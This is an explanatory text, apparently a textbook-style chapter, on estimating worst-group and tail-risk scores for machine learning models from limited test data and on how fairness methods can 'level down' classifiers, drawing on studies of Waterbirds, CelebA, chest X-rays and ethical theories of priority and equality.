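Many languages have entries for only a few features, so the researchers compared individual languages only within a sample of 100 that have 95 to 159 features each. In this sample, GPT-4o scored 70.2% on modern Hebrew, 69.8% on English and 25.4% on Maricopa, a Native American language. The correlation between digital status and GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.73 in the sample but 0.23 over all languages. Noisy scores for languages with few entries probably account for part of the difference.

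Averaging over languages involves the same choice of weights as averaging over films. A mean over languages gives Maricopa as much weight as Spanish and mostly reflects the lowest digital class, while a mean over speakers would mostly reflect a few dozen large languages. Arčon and colleagues have in mind linguists who use a model to help document an endangered language. These linguists need the score for languages with few digital resources, which can be far from either mean.

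## Estimating worst-group and tail scores from limited data

Worst-group and tail scores depend on a small part of the test data, so they are noisier than an average over all of it. They are also biased. The lowest of many measured group accuracies tends to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy, and the average of the worst sampled losses tends to underestimate the true tail loss.

### The margin of error in a small group

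If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test set has $n_g$ independent items from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_g}$. About 95% of such test sets give a measured accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. Halving this margin takes four times as many items.

The smallest training group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 133 images in the validation set and 642 in the test set, according to Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*. At 75% accuracy, the margin is

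$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{133}} = 7.4 \text{ points} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{642}} = 3.3 \text{ points}.$$

For all 5,794 test images together, it would be 1.1 points.

The table gives the worst-group accuracy that Le and colleagues list for five methods that all use group labels in training, validation or both. The last column gives the margin for a group of 642 images. The margin would be about half as large for a method that did worst on one of the landbird groups, which have 2,255 images each.

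| Method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Standard deviation between training runs | Margin from 642 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 93.0% | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| DFR | 91.5% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| CNC | 89.9% | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Group DRO | 87.0% | 0.1 | 2.6 |

The standard deviation only shows how much the result changes when researchers train again and test on the same images, though readers often take it for the whole uncertainty. Group DRO's standard deviation of 0.1 points amounts to less than one image out of 642. Testing on 642 new photographs would change the scores much more.

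Comparing two methods on the same images is more precise than comparing their separate margins of error, because both tend to fail on the same hard images. DFR and CNC differ by about 10 images. If they disagreed on 30 images, DFR would be right on 20 and CNC on 10, and 30 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 10% of the time. Researchers therefore need to publish how often two models disagree, because the two accuracies don't show this.

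The validation set is a weaker basis for decisions, because a developer choosing between training settings with 133 images can't reliably detect a difference of 2 or 3 points. Le and colleagues add that the validation images have the same balanced backgrounds as the test images, so methods tuned on them may look better than they would in practice.

### Why the lowest of many scores is too low

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of 20 groups, and the test set has 100 items from each group. Each group's measured accuracy is correct on average, with a standard error of 3 points. But the evaluator reports the lowest of the 20, which tends to be below 90% because of sampling error.

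Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a group has at most $t$ errors. For $m$ independent groups, the probability that none has more than $t$ errors is $F(t)^m$. The mean of a count equals the sum, over $t$, of its chance of exceeding $t$, so the expected number of errors in the worst group is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{100}\big(1-F(t)^{m}\big).$$

If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 groups, and each group has 100 independent test examples, a given group has at most 14 errors with a probability of 92.7%. The probability that all 20 groups do is only 0.927²⁰, or 22%, so there is a 78% chance that at least one group scores 85% or less. The worst group has 15.9 errors on average, which makes the expected worst-group accuracy 84.1%, about 6 points below the true value.

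Finer groups increase the bias because the minimum is over more scores and each score is noisier. The next table divides the same 2,000 items in different ways. The true accuracy is 90% in every group.

| Groups | Items per group | Expected worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 88.2% |
| 10 | 200 | 86.6% |
| 20 | 100 | 84.1% |
| 40 | 50 | 80.0% |
| 100 | 20 | 70.4% |

A model tested on 100 small groups can score 18 points lower on worst-group accuracy than an equally good model tested on five large groups. Worst-group accuracies are comparable only when they come from the same groups and the same number of items.

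The bias is largest when there is no real gap between groups. If one group's true score is 70% and the other 19 are at 90%, the lowest score almost always belongs to the weak group and averages about 70%. To check whether a gap is real, an evaluator can calculate what chance alone would produce. With 20 groups of 100, all truly at 90%, the lowest score is 82% or less in 18% of samples and 80% or less in 4% of them. A lowest score of 82% is therefore weak evidence that any group's true score is lower than the others'.

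Another check is to find the worst group on half of the data and score the model on that group in the other half. The second score is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on that group, but another group may have lower true accuracy, so the score tends to overstate worst-group accuracy.

### Measured gaps are too wide

Chance also raises the highest score. In the example with 20 groups, the best group averages 95.2%, so the expected gap between best and worst is 11 points even though all the groups are equal. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the gap or ratio between the best and worst group, and found that all six overstated the true differences in simulations with 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 groups. A model can therefore seem to treat speakers of 40 languages less equally than people in 15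 age bands just because there are more languages.

For one of the six, the variance between groups, they could calculate the bias exactly. Let $\mu_g$ be the true accuracy of group $g$, $a_g$ the measured accuracy and $\sigma_g$ its standard error. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{variance of the } a_g\big] = \text{variance of the } \mu_g + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\sigma_g^2 .$$

The second term is sampling noise. With 100 groups of 50 people, all truly at 80%, it is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. The measured accuracies then have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, even though the true accuracies are identical. The correction estimates the second term from the data and subtracts it from the variance of the measured accuracies, reporting zero if the result is negative.

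A confidence interval needs a second correction. Evaluators often compute one with the bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the test data with replacement and recalculating the result each time. The test data already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds about as much again, so Lum and colleagues subtract nearly twice as much noise from each bootstrap result. They simulated 1,000 test sets, each with 100 groups of 50, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

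| True accuracies | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Spread evenly from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

They then tested a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, using US census data from 1994. The smallest of their eight age bands held 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Without the corrections, the model's success in finding high earners seemed to vary between age bands and between racial groups. With them, the intervals for these differences included zero, so the data neither establish a difference nor rule one out.

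### Why a sampled tail looks too mild

The average loss over the worst share of a sample, the usual estimate of CVaR, is too low on average. The reason follows from the minimisation formula in the first section. Let $G(t)$ be the expression $t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(\ell-t)_+]$ for the whole population, $\hat G(t)$ the same expression for the sample, and $t^*$ the threshold that minimises $G$. Then

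$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}} = \min_t \hat G(t) \le \hat G(t^*),$$
$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\hat G(t^*)\big] = G(t^*) = \mathrm{CVaR}.$$

The sample estimate of CVaR is biased low because it uses the threshold that gives the smallest value on that sample. Worst-group loss is biased high because its estimate is the largest of several noisy group losses.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers have a loss of 100 and the rest have none, so the CVaR of the worst 1% is 100. In a sample of 100 answers, the worst 1% is a single answer. Since 37% of such samples contain no bad answer and give an estimate of zero, the estimate averages 63. With 1,000 answers, it averages 88. A developer with a small test set will therefore tend to underestimate the tail loss.

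Errors in the individual losses push the estimate in the opposite direction. With 1,000 items, the worst 1% is ten items. Suppose their losses range from 3 to 5 on a scale of 0 to 10 and average 4. If a grader wrongly gives a harmless answer a 10, that answer enters the tail and replaces the item with a loss of 3. The CVaR rises from 4 to 4.7, while the mean over all items rises by only 0.01. A person can easily check the ten items in the tail, but this will find only the errors that raised the score. To find severe failures that the grader missed, someone also has to read a sample of the answers outside the tail.

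### Intervals for small counts and many groups

The margin formula above fails for very small groups. If a model gets all six items in a group right, the formula gives 100% with a margin of zero. An exact interval instead includes every true accuracy that could plausibly have produced six right answers out of six. A model with a true accuracy of 54% would get all six right 0.54⁶ ≈ 2.5% of the time, so the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%.

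*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) tests another repair, which pools all the groups to estimate how much results vary from person to person, then divides that estimate by each group's size to calculate the group's interval. In experiments with hospital data, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and much more often than intervals based on each group's own data.

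The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses the true value. With 95% intervals for 20 independent groups, the chance that all 20 contain their true values is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate among the groups, so each gets a 99.75% interval. For a group of 100 items at 90% accuracy, this widens the margin from 5.9 to 9.1 points. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the true worst-group accuracy is no lower than the lowest of the 20 lower limits.

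All these formulas assume independent items. Herlihy and colleagues also analysed five commercial systems' transcriptions of 4,282 speech recordings from only 105 speakers. A system that mistranscribes someone once will probably do so again, so the recordings hold much less information than 4,282 independent ones would. When the researchers treated the recordings as independent, the combination of race and gender seemed to affect the error rate beyond their separate effects (p < 0.001). After they averaged each speaker's error rates, the data no longer supported that conclusion, and the intervals were much wider.

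### Borrowing from related groups

One of Herlihy and colleagues' test sets had 5,000 diabetes patients. It included 620 women over 80, but only six of them were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of age, sex and race had fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which hides how well the model performs on them.

The alternative is to use what other groups reveal about the small one. The simplest version moves each group's score towards the overall average by an amount that depends on how noisy the score is. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies between groups and $\bar a$ the average, the estimate is

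$$\hat\mu_g = \bar a + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}\,(a_g-\bar a).$$

Suppose the average is 85%, $\tau$ is 5 points and a group scores 50%. If it has six items, its standard error is about 15 points, the fraction is about 0.1 and the estimate is 81%. If it has 600 items, the fraction is 0.92 and the estimate is 53%.

Herlihy and colleagues instead use a regression to predict each group's score from its age band, sex and race, its average medical characteristics, and a separate term for each combination of age band, sex and race. A penalty on large coefficients gives a group its own adjustment only if the data support one. For six measures of a model that refers patients to a care programme, the estimates were much more accurate than scores computed separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the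 true value about as often as they should.

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, earlier modelled the distribution of a predictor's risk scores for each group and outcome, then calculated error rates from the fitted distribution. They tested this on samples of 10,000 from a simulated population of five million whose true results they knew. In each of six settings, at least one of their models was more accurate than scores calculated separately for each group. However, when the true pattern depended on combinations such as race and age, a model that left these out had much larger errors than the separate scores. They recommend checking the model's fit in each group and using the separate scores where it fits badly. Their intervals were slightly too narrow, and in Herlihy and colleagues' comparison they contained the true value far less often than they should.

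Pooling can hide the groups that worst-group scores are meant to find. If the model's true accuracy for the six women is only 50%, the pooled estimate of 81% is much too high. Even when the assumptions hold, the lowest pooled estimate tends to overstate the worst group's score, because averaging over each group's possible scores ignores the chance that one group is unusually bad. Reporting the raw count beside the pooled estimate shows the reader how much of the estimate came from other groups.

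### Spending the test budget

An evaluator who can still collect data can do better than pooling by using stratified sampling, which draws a fixed number of items from each group. Measuring 90% accuracy with a margin of error of 3 points takes about 385 items. A random sample would need about 38,500 items to include that many from a group that makes up 1% of the population, while a stratified sample of 20 groups needs only 7,700. Weighting each group's score by its share of the population then recovers the ordinary average, as Sagawa and colleagues did for Waterbirds.

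Taking the same number of samples from each group suits a worst-group score. For a single score that combines several parts, the best plan gives more samples to the parts that contribute more uncertainty. If part $g$ contributes a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$ and gets a share $w_g$ of the budget, the squared error is proportional to $\sum_g \sigma_g^2/w_g$, which is smallest when $w_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$. For two parts with standard deviations of 1 and 3, this sum is 20 with equal shares and 16 with shares of 25% and 75%.

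Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, applied this rule to the worst share of runs of a process with several steps, such as a language model that answers a question and then reviews its answer. Complete runs seldom reach the situations that lead to the worst results. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a small pilot sample from every situation that can arise, and fit a provisional model of the whole process.
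2. Use that model to calculate how strongly the randomness in each situation affects the CVaR of the final result.
3. Spend the rest of the budget in proportion to these effects, with a minimum for every situation in case the pilot missed something.

On CliffWalking, a standard simulated task in which an agent must avoid falling off a cliff, the squared error was 76% lower than with complete runs on the same budget, and 41% lower than when the researchers sampled each situation according to how often it occurs.

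The method can also do worse than sampling every situation equally. When the tail depended on all situations to the same degree, the method's squared error was four to five times that of equal sampling, because unequal sampling could not help and the pilot misjudged the shares. It also did worse with two of six language models on multiple-choice questions, where the pilot missed rare bad outcomes. Bourigault and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the method's shares with shares based on how often each situation occurs. This version had the lowest error for five of the six models.

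Sampling for the tail is unnecessary if fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs fall short of the best possible result. The worst $\alpha$ then contains all the imperfect runs, and the CVaR depends only on the mean, as it does for right-or-wrong scores. On financial questions where failures were this rare, a sampling plan designed to estimate the mean was usually more accurate. To use the method, the evaluator must also be able to restart the process from any situation. In the language model tests, the researchers sampled from recorded distributions of answers, so the savings have not yet been shown on live systems.

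### Upper limits from the ranked losses

A developer who needs a guarantee that a quantile or CVaR stays below some limit, whatever the shape of the loss distribution, can get one from ranked losses. If 100 test items are drawn independently from the population that the model will serve, each item's loss has at most a 99% chance of falling below the true 99% quantile. The chance that all 100 do is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%, so the largest observed loss is an upper limit for the quantile with only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence takes 299 items, or 59 for the 95% quantile.

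*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea from one quantile to all of them. For every observed loss, the method calculates the smallest share of the population that could plausibly lie at or below it. The resulting curve gives an upper limit for every quantile at once, and averaging those limits over the worst 5% gives an upper limit for the CVaR. The same curve works for any spectral risk measure, so the evaluator can choose the measure afterwards without losing the guarantee.

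The difficulty lies in the part of the population beyond the largest observed loss. A classic method of drawing such a curve, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, lowers the observed share by the same amount everywhere. With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the amount is $\sqrt{\ln 20/2000}$, or 3.9 points. The calculation must therefore assume that 3.9% of the population has the highest loss possible. If that is 10 and the worst observed losses are all about 4, the limit for the CVaR of the worst 5% is

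$$\frac{3.9\%\times 10 + 1.1\%\times 4}{5\%} \approx 8.6,$$

more than twice the observed value. A loss with no maximum would have no finite limit at all. Snell and colleagues therefore use a curve that is tighter in the tail and looser elsewhere. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) describes a later approach that adds a correction directly to the CVaR calculated from the sample and gives tighter limits.

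Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, use these limits to choose a language model's instructions, or prompt. In their illustration, an organisation has 25 candidate prompts and wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score below 0.05. For one prompt, 39 clean answers (all scoring below 0.05) would be enough, since 0.925³⁹ is just under 5%. With 25 candidates, Snell and colleagues' rule divides the permitted 5% chance of error by 25, so each prompt needs 80 clean answers. The guarantee then covers all the prompts that pass, so the organisation can use the same data to pick the most helpful of them. Zollo and colleagues applied the method to chat, summaries of medical questions and code generation, with open models of up to 40 billion parameters.

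The guarantee holds only if the test items come from the same population as the items the model is used on. Zollo and colleagues extend some of the limits to cases where the two populations differ.

### What a report must state

A reader can judge a worst-group or tail score only if the report includes:

- the full list of groups, any that the evaluator merged or dropped, and whether the evaluator drew up the list before seeing the scores
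- the number of independent people or items in each group, separately for the validation and test sets
- every group's score with an interval, and whether the intervals allow for the number of groups
- whether a "±" describes repeated training runs or the choice of test items
- whether the score for the worst group comes from the data that identified it as the worst
- for a gap between groups, whether the figure includes a correction for sampling noise
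- for a pooled estimate, the raw score and the assumptions that connect the groups
- for a tail score, the tail fraction, the number of items in the tail, the highest possible loss, and how many of those items a person has checked
- how the evaluator drew the items, and the weights used in any average

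## Fair face classifiers: raising the worst group or lowering the rest

A developer who knows each group's score and its margin of error still has to choose a model. Many fairness methods try to minimize the gap between groups. In experiments on photographs of faces, such methods often narrowed the gap by making the classifier worse for every group. The developer therefore needs a rule that distinguishes helping the worse-off group from harming the better-off one.

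### Smaller gaps, worse classifiers

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA, the celebrity face dataset that Sagawa and colleagues had used to test group DRO. The classifiers learned to recognise 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses, bangs and grey hair, and the team compared the results for men and women. Many fairness methods try to equalise the true positive rate, or recall, across groups.

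The researchers compared seven existing methods with ordinary classifiers of the same design. The table gives averages over the 13 attributes for four of those methods and one of their own. Each block starts with the ordinary classifier for that design.

| Training | True positive rate, better group | True positive rate, worse group | Gap (points) | Accuracy, worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary, one network per attribute** | 73.9% | 61.3% | 12.5 | 90.1% |
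| Penalty on the gap | 56.1% | 52.3% | 3.8 | 87.9% |
| Extra synthetic faces (the researchers' method) | 74.1% | 59.8% | 14.3 | 90.4% |
| **Ordinary, one network for all attributes** | 72.3% | 57.1% | 15.2 | 89.5% |
| Extra weight on rare groups | 67.4% | 59.7% | 7.7 | 89.1% |
| Separate final layer for each gender | 75.6% | 66.1% | 9.6 | 88.9% |
| **Ordinary, smaller network** | 80.9% | 72.9% | 8.0 | 91.4% |
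| Training on blends of the two groups | 47.9% | 44.3% | 3.6 | 86.4% |

The penalty cut the gap by more than two thirds, but it also lowered the true positive rate by 9 points in the worse group and 18 points in the better one. The gap in accuracy widened from 4.3 to 6.6 points. All seven methods lowered accuracy for the worse group, by between 0.1 and 5.1 points.

Zietlow and colleagues write that, of all the methods they tested, only their own improves results for the disadvantaged group. The claim holds for accuracy, which their method raised by 0.2 points, but not for the true positive rate, which it lowered by 1.6 points in the worse group. Giving rare groups extra weight raised that rate, and a separate final layer raised it for both groups. The researchers prefer worst-group accuracy because a classifier that answers "yes" to every face has a perfect true positive rate. But missed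 faces barely lower accuracy when few people have the attribute, so a report needs both metrics for each group.

### Why the penalty has little to correct

Zietlow and colleagues explain the result by splitting a group's error into three parts. Noise $N$ comes from disagreement among the people who label the data, bias $B$ from a model's inability to fit the data, and variance $V$ from the extra error on new items. For two groups, the gap in error is

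$$\big|(N_1+B_1+V_1)-(N_2+B_2+V_2)\big|.$$

A simple model trained on a small table of data has large errors of the first two kinds, and these appear in the training data, where a penalty can act on them. A large image network can fit every training photograph, which is also why group DRO failed without regularization. Image collections usually have one label per photograph, so no disagreement is visible. Both $N$ and $B$ are then close to zero, and the gap is about $|V_1-V_2|$, which appears only on new photographs, so a penalty computed on the training data has no gap to reduce.

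The gap on new photographs can still shrink if the network gets worse. Replacing a random half of the ordinary classifier's answers with "no" would lower its true positive rates from 73.9% and 61.3% to about 37% and 31%, halving the gap. Zietlow and colleagues suspect that the penalty works partly by adding noise to training, though they did not test this.

Their own remedy is more varied training data. They match each photograph with similar ones that have the same label, and an image generator produces new faces that lie between them. One version makes new faces mainly for whichever group currently does worst on held-out data. When the groups were men and women, this targeting made almost no difference. In another test, they defined four groups by gender and attribute, as Sagawa and colleagues had done, and averaged the results over 32 attributes. With these groups there was a trade-off,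 as targeting raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. Untargeted synthetic faces left both almost unchanged.

### The same pattern in chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared nine methods on two datasets totalling about 600,000 X-rays, with groups defined by sex, age, and race or ethnicity. Some methods tried to equalise error rates, and others, including group DRO, tried to help the worst group. None did significantly better for the worst group than sampling all groups equally often.

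Three of the methods penalize unequal error rates, and the researchers increased the penalty in steps. A strong penalty closed the gaps between ethnic groups, but the AUC fell and the predicted probabilities became less reliable for every group. The fall in AUC means that the model became worse at ranking patients, which a change of decision threshold cannot cause. When the researchers instead chose each penalty's strength by the AUC of the worst group, the chosen penalties were weak and the gaps remained.

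Some of the gaps may come from the labels. A radiologist reread 1,200 reports that a program had labelled "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were least reliable for patients over 80, the age group on which the models also did worst. Zhang and colleagues conclude that not every gap needs correcting, because a task can be harder for some patients, in which case equalising the scores could leave everyone worse off.

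Researchers have since found similar problems outside image classification. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six ways of adjusting the output of a system that warns colleges about struggling students, using 42,138 student records. None consistently improved equity, and improvements for one group came with new disparities for another. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta uses under a legal settlement to even out who sees ads for opportunities. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. In simulations of an advertising platform, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that requiring the same number of ad impressions as before prevented this kind of loss.

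### The cheapest way to close a gap

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down follows from the way developers choose fair models. (Russell also worked on the face study.) Requiring equal recall doesn't determine how high recall should be, since two groups are equal whether both have 90% or both have 10%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model among those with a small gap between groups.

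When a program changes its answers to alter a group's recall, the first changes reduce accuracy only slightly, because it can start with cases on which it is almost undecided. Later changes reduce accuracy more. Suppose the accuracy loss for each group grows with the square of the change in its recall, and the gap between two groups is 20 points. Closing the gap by raising the worse group 20 points loses 400 units of accuracy. Raising it by 10 and lowering the better group by 10 loses only 100 + 100 = 200, so closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy means making the better group worse off.

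Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code of two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. Both toolkits closed gaps by raising the worse group's rates and lowering the better group's. This result is milder than the face study's, because the worse group gained. The objection is that lowering the better group's rates did nothing to help the worse group. The toolkits' usual reports give only the gap, so a developer would not notice which group had lost.

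### Three models and four rules

Suppose a developer can choose among three models, with these accuracies for two equally large groups.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| Second group | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Gap | 15 points | 0 points | 8 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Average accuracy | 87.5% | 80% | 86% |

B has the smallest gap, although it is the worst model for the first group and no better than A for the second. A rule based only on the gap would rate 10% for both groups just as highly.

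Minimax picks C. Without C, it would rank A and B equally, because it depends only on the worst group's result. No other model can be better for every group than the one minimax picks, since such a model would also have a higher minimum. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) calls this property weak Pareto optimality. The chosen model can still be worse than necessary for some groups, because another model could be as good for the worst group and better for them.

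Both A and C dominate B, so Pareto dominance rules B out. It does not rank A against C, because each is better for one group. It also depends on which models exist, so B would pass if nobody had trained A or C.

A has the lower average error as long as the first group makes up more than two sevenths of the people. With 10,000 people in each group, A makes 500 + 2,000 = 2,500 mistakes and C makes 1,000 + 1,800 = 2,800. C makes 200 fewer mistakes in the second group but 500 more in the first, so someone who prefers C has to consider a mistake in the second group at least 2.5 times as bad as one in the first.

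A developer can also combine two of these rules by subtracting a penalty for the gap from the average. If the better group scores $h$, the worse group scores $l$ and the penalty has strength $\lambda$, then

$$\frac{h+l}{2}-\lambda(h-l)=\Big(\tfrac12-\lambda\Big)h+\Big(\tfrac12+\lambda\Big)l.$$

Below $\lambda=\tfrac12$, both groups have positive weights and the worse one counts for more, as in a spectral risk measure, so a dominated model can never score highest. At $\lambda=\tfrac12$ the score is worst-group accuracy. Above that, the better group has a negative weight, so a model can raise its score by doing worse on that group, which is leveling down. Here A scores highest for $\lambda$ below about 0.21, C from there up to 0.75, and B beyond that.

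### Repairing minimax

If two models have the same worst-group score, leximin compares their second-lowest scores, then their third-lowest, until it finds a difference. It ranks the three models in the order C, A, B. It also never prefers a dominated model to the one that dominates it. If one model scores at least as high for every group and higher for at least one, then each of its scores, sorted from lowest to highest, is at least as high as the other model's score in the same position. The first difference must therefore be in its favour.

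Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, repair minimax differently. They discard every dominated model, then choose the remaining model with the lowest worst-group risk (expected loss). This also selects C, or A if only A and B are available. With three groups, the two repairs can give different results. Scores of (80, 85, 95) and (80, 88, 90) tie under minimax Pareto fairness because neither dominates the other, while leximin selects the second.

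Martinez and colleagues also prove that no model with equal risk for all groups is better for any group than the minimax Pareto model. If an equal-risk model has risk $r$ for every group, its worst-group risk is $r$. The minimax Pareto model's worst-group risk is at most $r$, so its risk for every group is at most $r$. Even an authority that insists on a zero gap should therefore start from C. Making C worse for the first group until the gap closes would give 82% for both groups, which still beats B. Martinez and colleagues leave that step to policymakers.

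With more than two groups, choosing the model with the smallest gap between its best and worst groups can lower the worst group's score, even among Pareto-optimal models. For example, a model with group scores of (95, 80, 82) has a gap of 15 points and a minimum of 80, while one with scores of (85, 78, 84) has a gap of 7 points and a minimum of 78.

Measured accuracies hardly ever tie exactly, so leximin's tie-break would seldom apply. Minimax and leximin would both prefer C to a model with 99% and 81.9%, giving up 9 points in one group for a difference in the other that is well within the margin of error. Treating scores within a point of each other as tied can make the preferences circular. Among models with accuracies of (95, 80), (90, 81) and (85, 82), the first beats the second and the second beats the third, because their minimums count as tied and the other group decides. But the third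 beats the first, whose minimum is 2 points lower. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping every model within a point of the best minimum, here the second and the third, and choosing the one with the highest accuracy on the next-worst group.

### Utility, the least advantaged and priority

These rules resemble positions in moral and political philosophy. Choosing by the average fits utilitarianism, which gives the same weight to equal gains and losses, whoever has them. The economist John Harsanyi defended this by imagining someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society. Such a person would want the highest average, and so would choose A.

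In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls also imagined people choosing rules without knowing their own position, but he thought they would not gamble with their life prospects. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Minimax has the same form, and Rawls also described a version that works like leximin. But he was writing about a society's basic institutions and people's prospects over a whole life, so the group with the lowest score on one classifier need not be the least advantaged in his sense. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise distinguish groups that are disadvantaged by a model's performance from groups with a history of disadvantage.

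Derek Parfit called the main argument against valuing equality in itself the levelling-down objection. Suppose some people cannot get public housing. If inequality is bad in itself, closing public housing for everyone would be an improvement in one respect, even though nobody would be better off. Many people find this absurd because they believe one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Applied to the models, the objection is that B is no better than A for anyone. It counts most against people who value only equality. Many egalitarians also value welfare, and they can say that B is better than A in one respect but worse overall.

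Parfit set out an alternative he called the priority view, under which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. He compared this to altitude, since people high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down.

An evaluator can give priority to worse-off groups by weighting large losses more than proportionally. For example, one can raise each group's error rate to a power $p > 1$, average the results, and prefer the classifier with the lowest average.

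| Power | A (errors 5%, 20%) | B (20%, 20%) | C (10%, 18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 12.5 | 20 | 14 |
| $p=2$ | 212.5 | 400 | 212 |
| $p=3$ | 4,062.5 | 8,000 | 3,416 |

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, and A wins. C wins narrowly with $p=2$ and clearly with $p=3$. As $p$ grows, the largest error rate outweighs all the others and the ranking becomes that of leximin. B never wins, because lowering any group's loss always improves the score. Each group's weight depends on its own loss, not on that loss's rank among the others as in a spectral measure.

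The table applies the weighting to groups, but the priority view applies it to individual people. If every mistake does the same harm, A leaves 2,500 people equally badly off and C leaves 2,800, so a priority rule applied to individuals picks A for any $p$. Justifying C requires a further fact about the second group, such as that its members are already worse off, that a mistake harms them more, or that the same people suffer repeated mistakes.

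### When equality matters although no score rises

Equality can also matter for its effects, for example when groups compete. Suppose each group has 100 qualified applicants, and an employer shortlists those the model recognises as qualified, then fills 50 jobs by lot from the list. The accuracies of the three models now stand for the share of qualified applicants each model recognises.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
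|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people on the shortlist | 175 | 160 | 172 |
| Chance of a job, first group | 27.1% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Chance of a job, second group | 22.9% | 25.0% | 23.8% |

B recognises no more of the second group than A, but it gives them a better chance of a job because fewer rivals are on the list. An evaluator who applies minimax to the chances of a job instead of the model's scores therefore picks B. Moving from A to B then transfers chances from one group to the other, so it isn't levelling down. In cancer screening, though, missing a tumour in one patient doesn't help another unless treatment is scarce. Before calling a change levelling down, an evaluator should therefore check whether the score measures what people receive.

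Status is harder to measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools after being ordered to desegregate them, a decision the US Supreme Court upheld in 1971. Everyone lost the pools, and the closure also signalled to Black residents that the city would rather have no pools than share them. When Benton County, Oregon, was sued over its plan to let same-sex couples marry, it suspended all marriage licences until the courts had settled the state's law. This also took something from everyone, but it was a temporary step towards equal rights for same-sex couples. Lowering everyone to the same level can therefore entrench a group's inferior status or challenge it, and the numbers would be the same in both cases.

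Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down where it removes an entrenched advantage, such as the much larger budgets of men's college sports. They also suggest that developers could temporarily lower a model's accuracy for a favoured group to press its owner to improve it for the others. In medicine this would harm patients, and refusing to release the model would apply similar pressure without harming them. In general, they complain that developers rarely give any such reason and level down simply because it is convenient.

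### Minimum rates

As an alternative to equality, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which are floors like those in the first section, applied to a rate such as recall, precision or the share of people who get a positive decision. The developer picks the most accurate model that meets the floor for every group. Lowering a group's rate never helps to meet a floor, so the developer has no incentive to do it unless it allows a gain for another group. This resembles the philosophical view that justice requires everyone to have enough but allows inequality above that level.

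Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this on US census data, where an ordinary classifier predicts a high income much less often for women than for men. Enforcing equal rates raised the women's rate, lowered the men's, and made the classifier less accurate for men. Setting a minimum rate equal to the one women reached under that method gave women the same gain and changed nothing for men. Raising the minimum to the men's original rate closed the gap completely but reduced accuracy more. The method sets a separate decision threshold for each group, so the program needs to know or infer each person's group. The researchers used results from the training data because the patterns were clearer there, so the results show how the method behaves but not how much a developer would gain on new cases.

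A minimum for a single rate is easy to game. A classifier that labels everyone positive meets any minimum for recall or for the rate of positive decisions, so the developer should also set a minimum for precision. The evaluator also has to allow for the margin of error in each group's rate.

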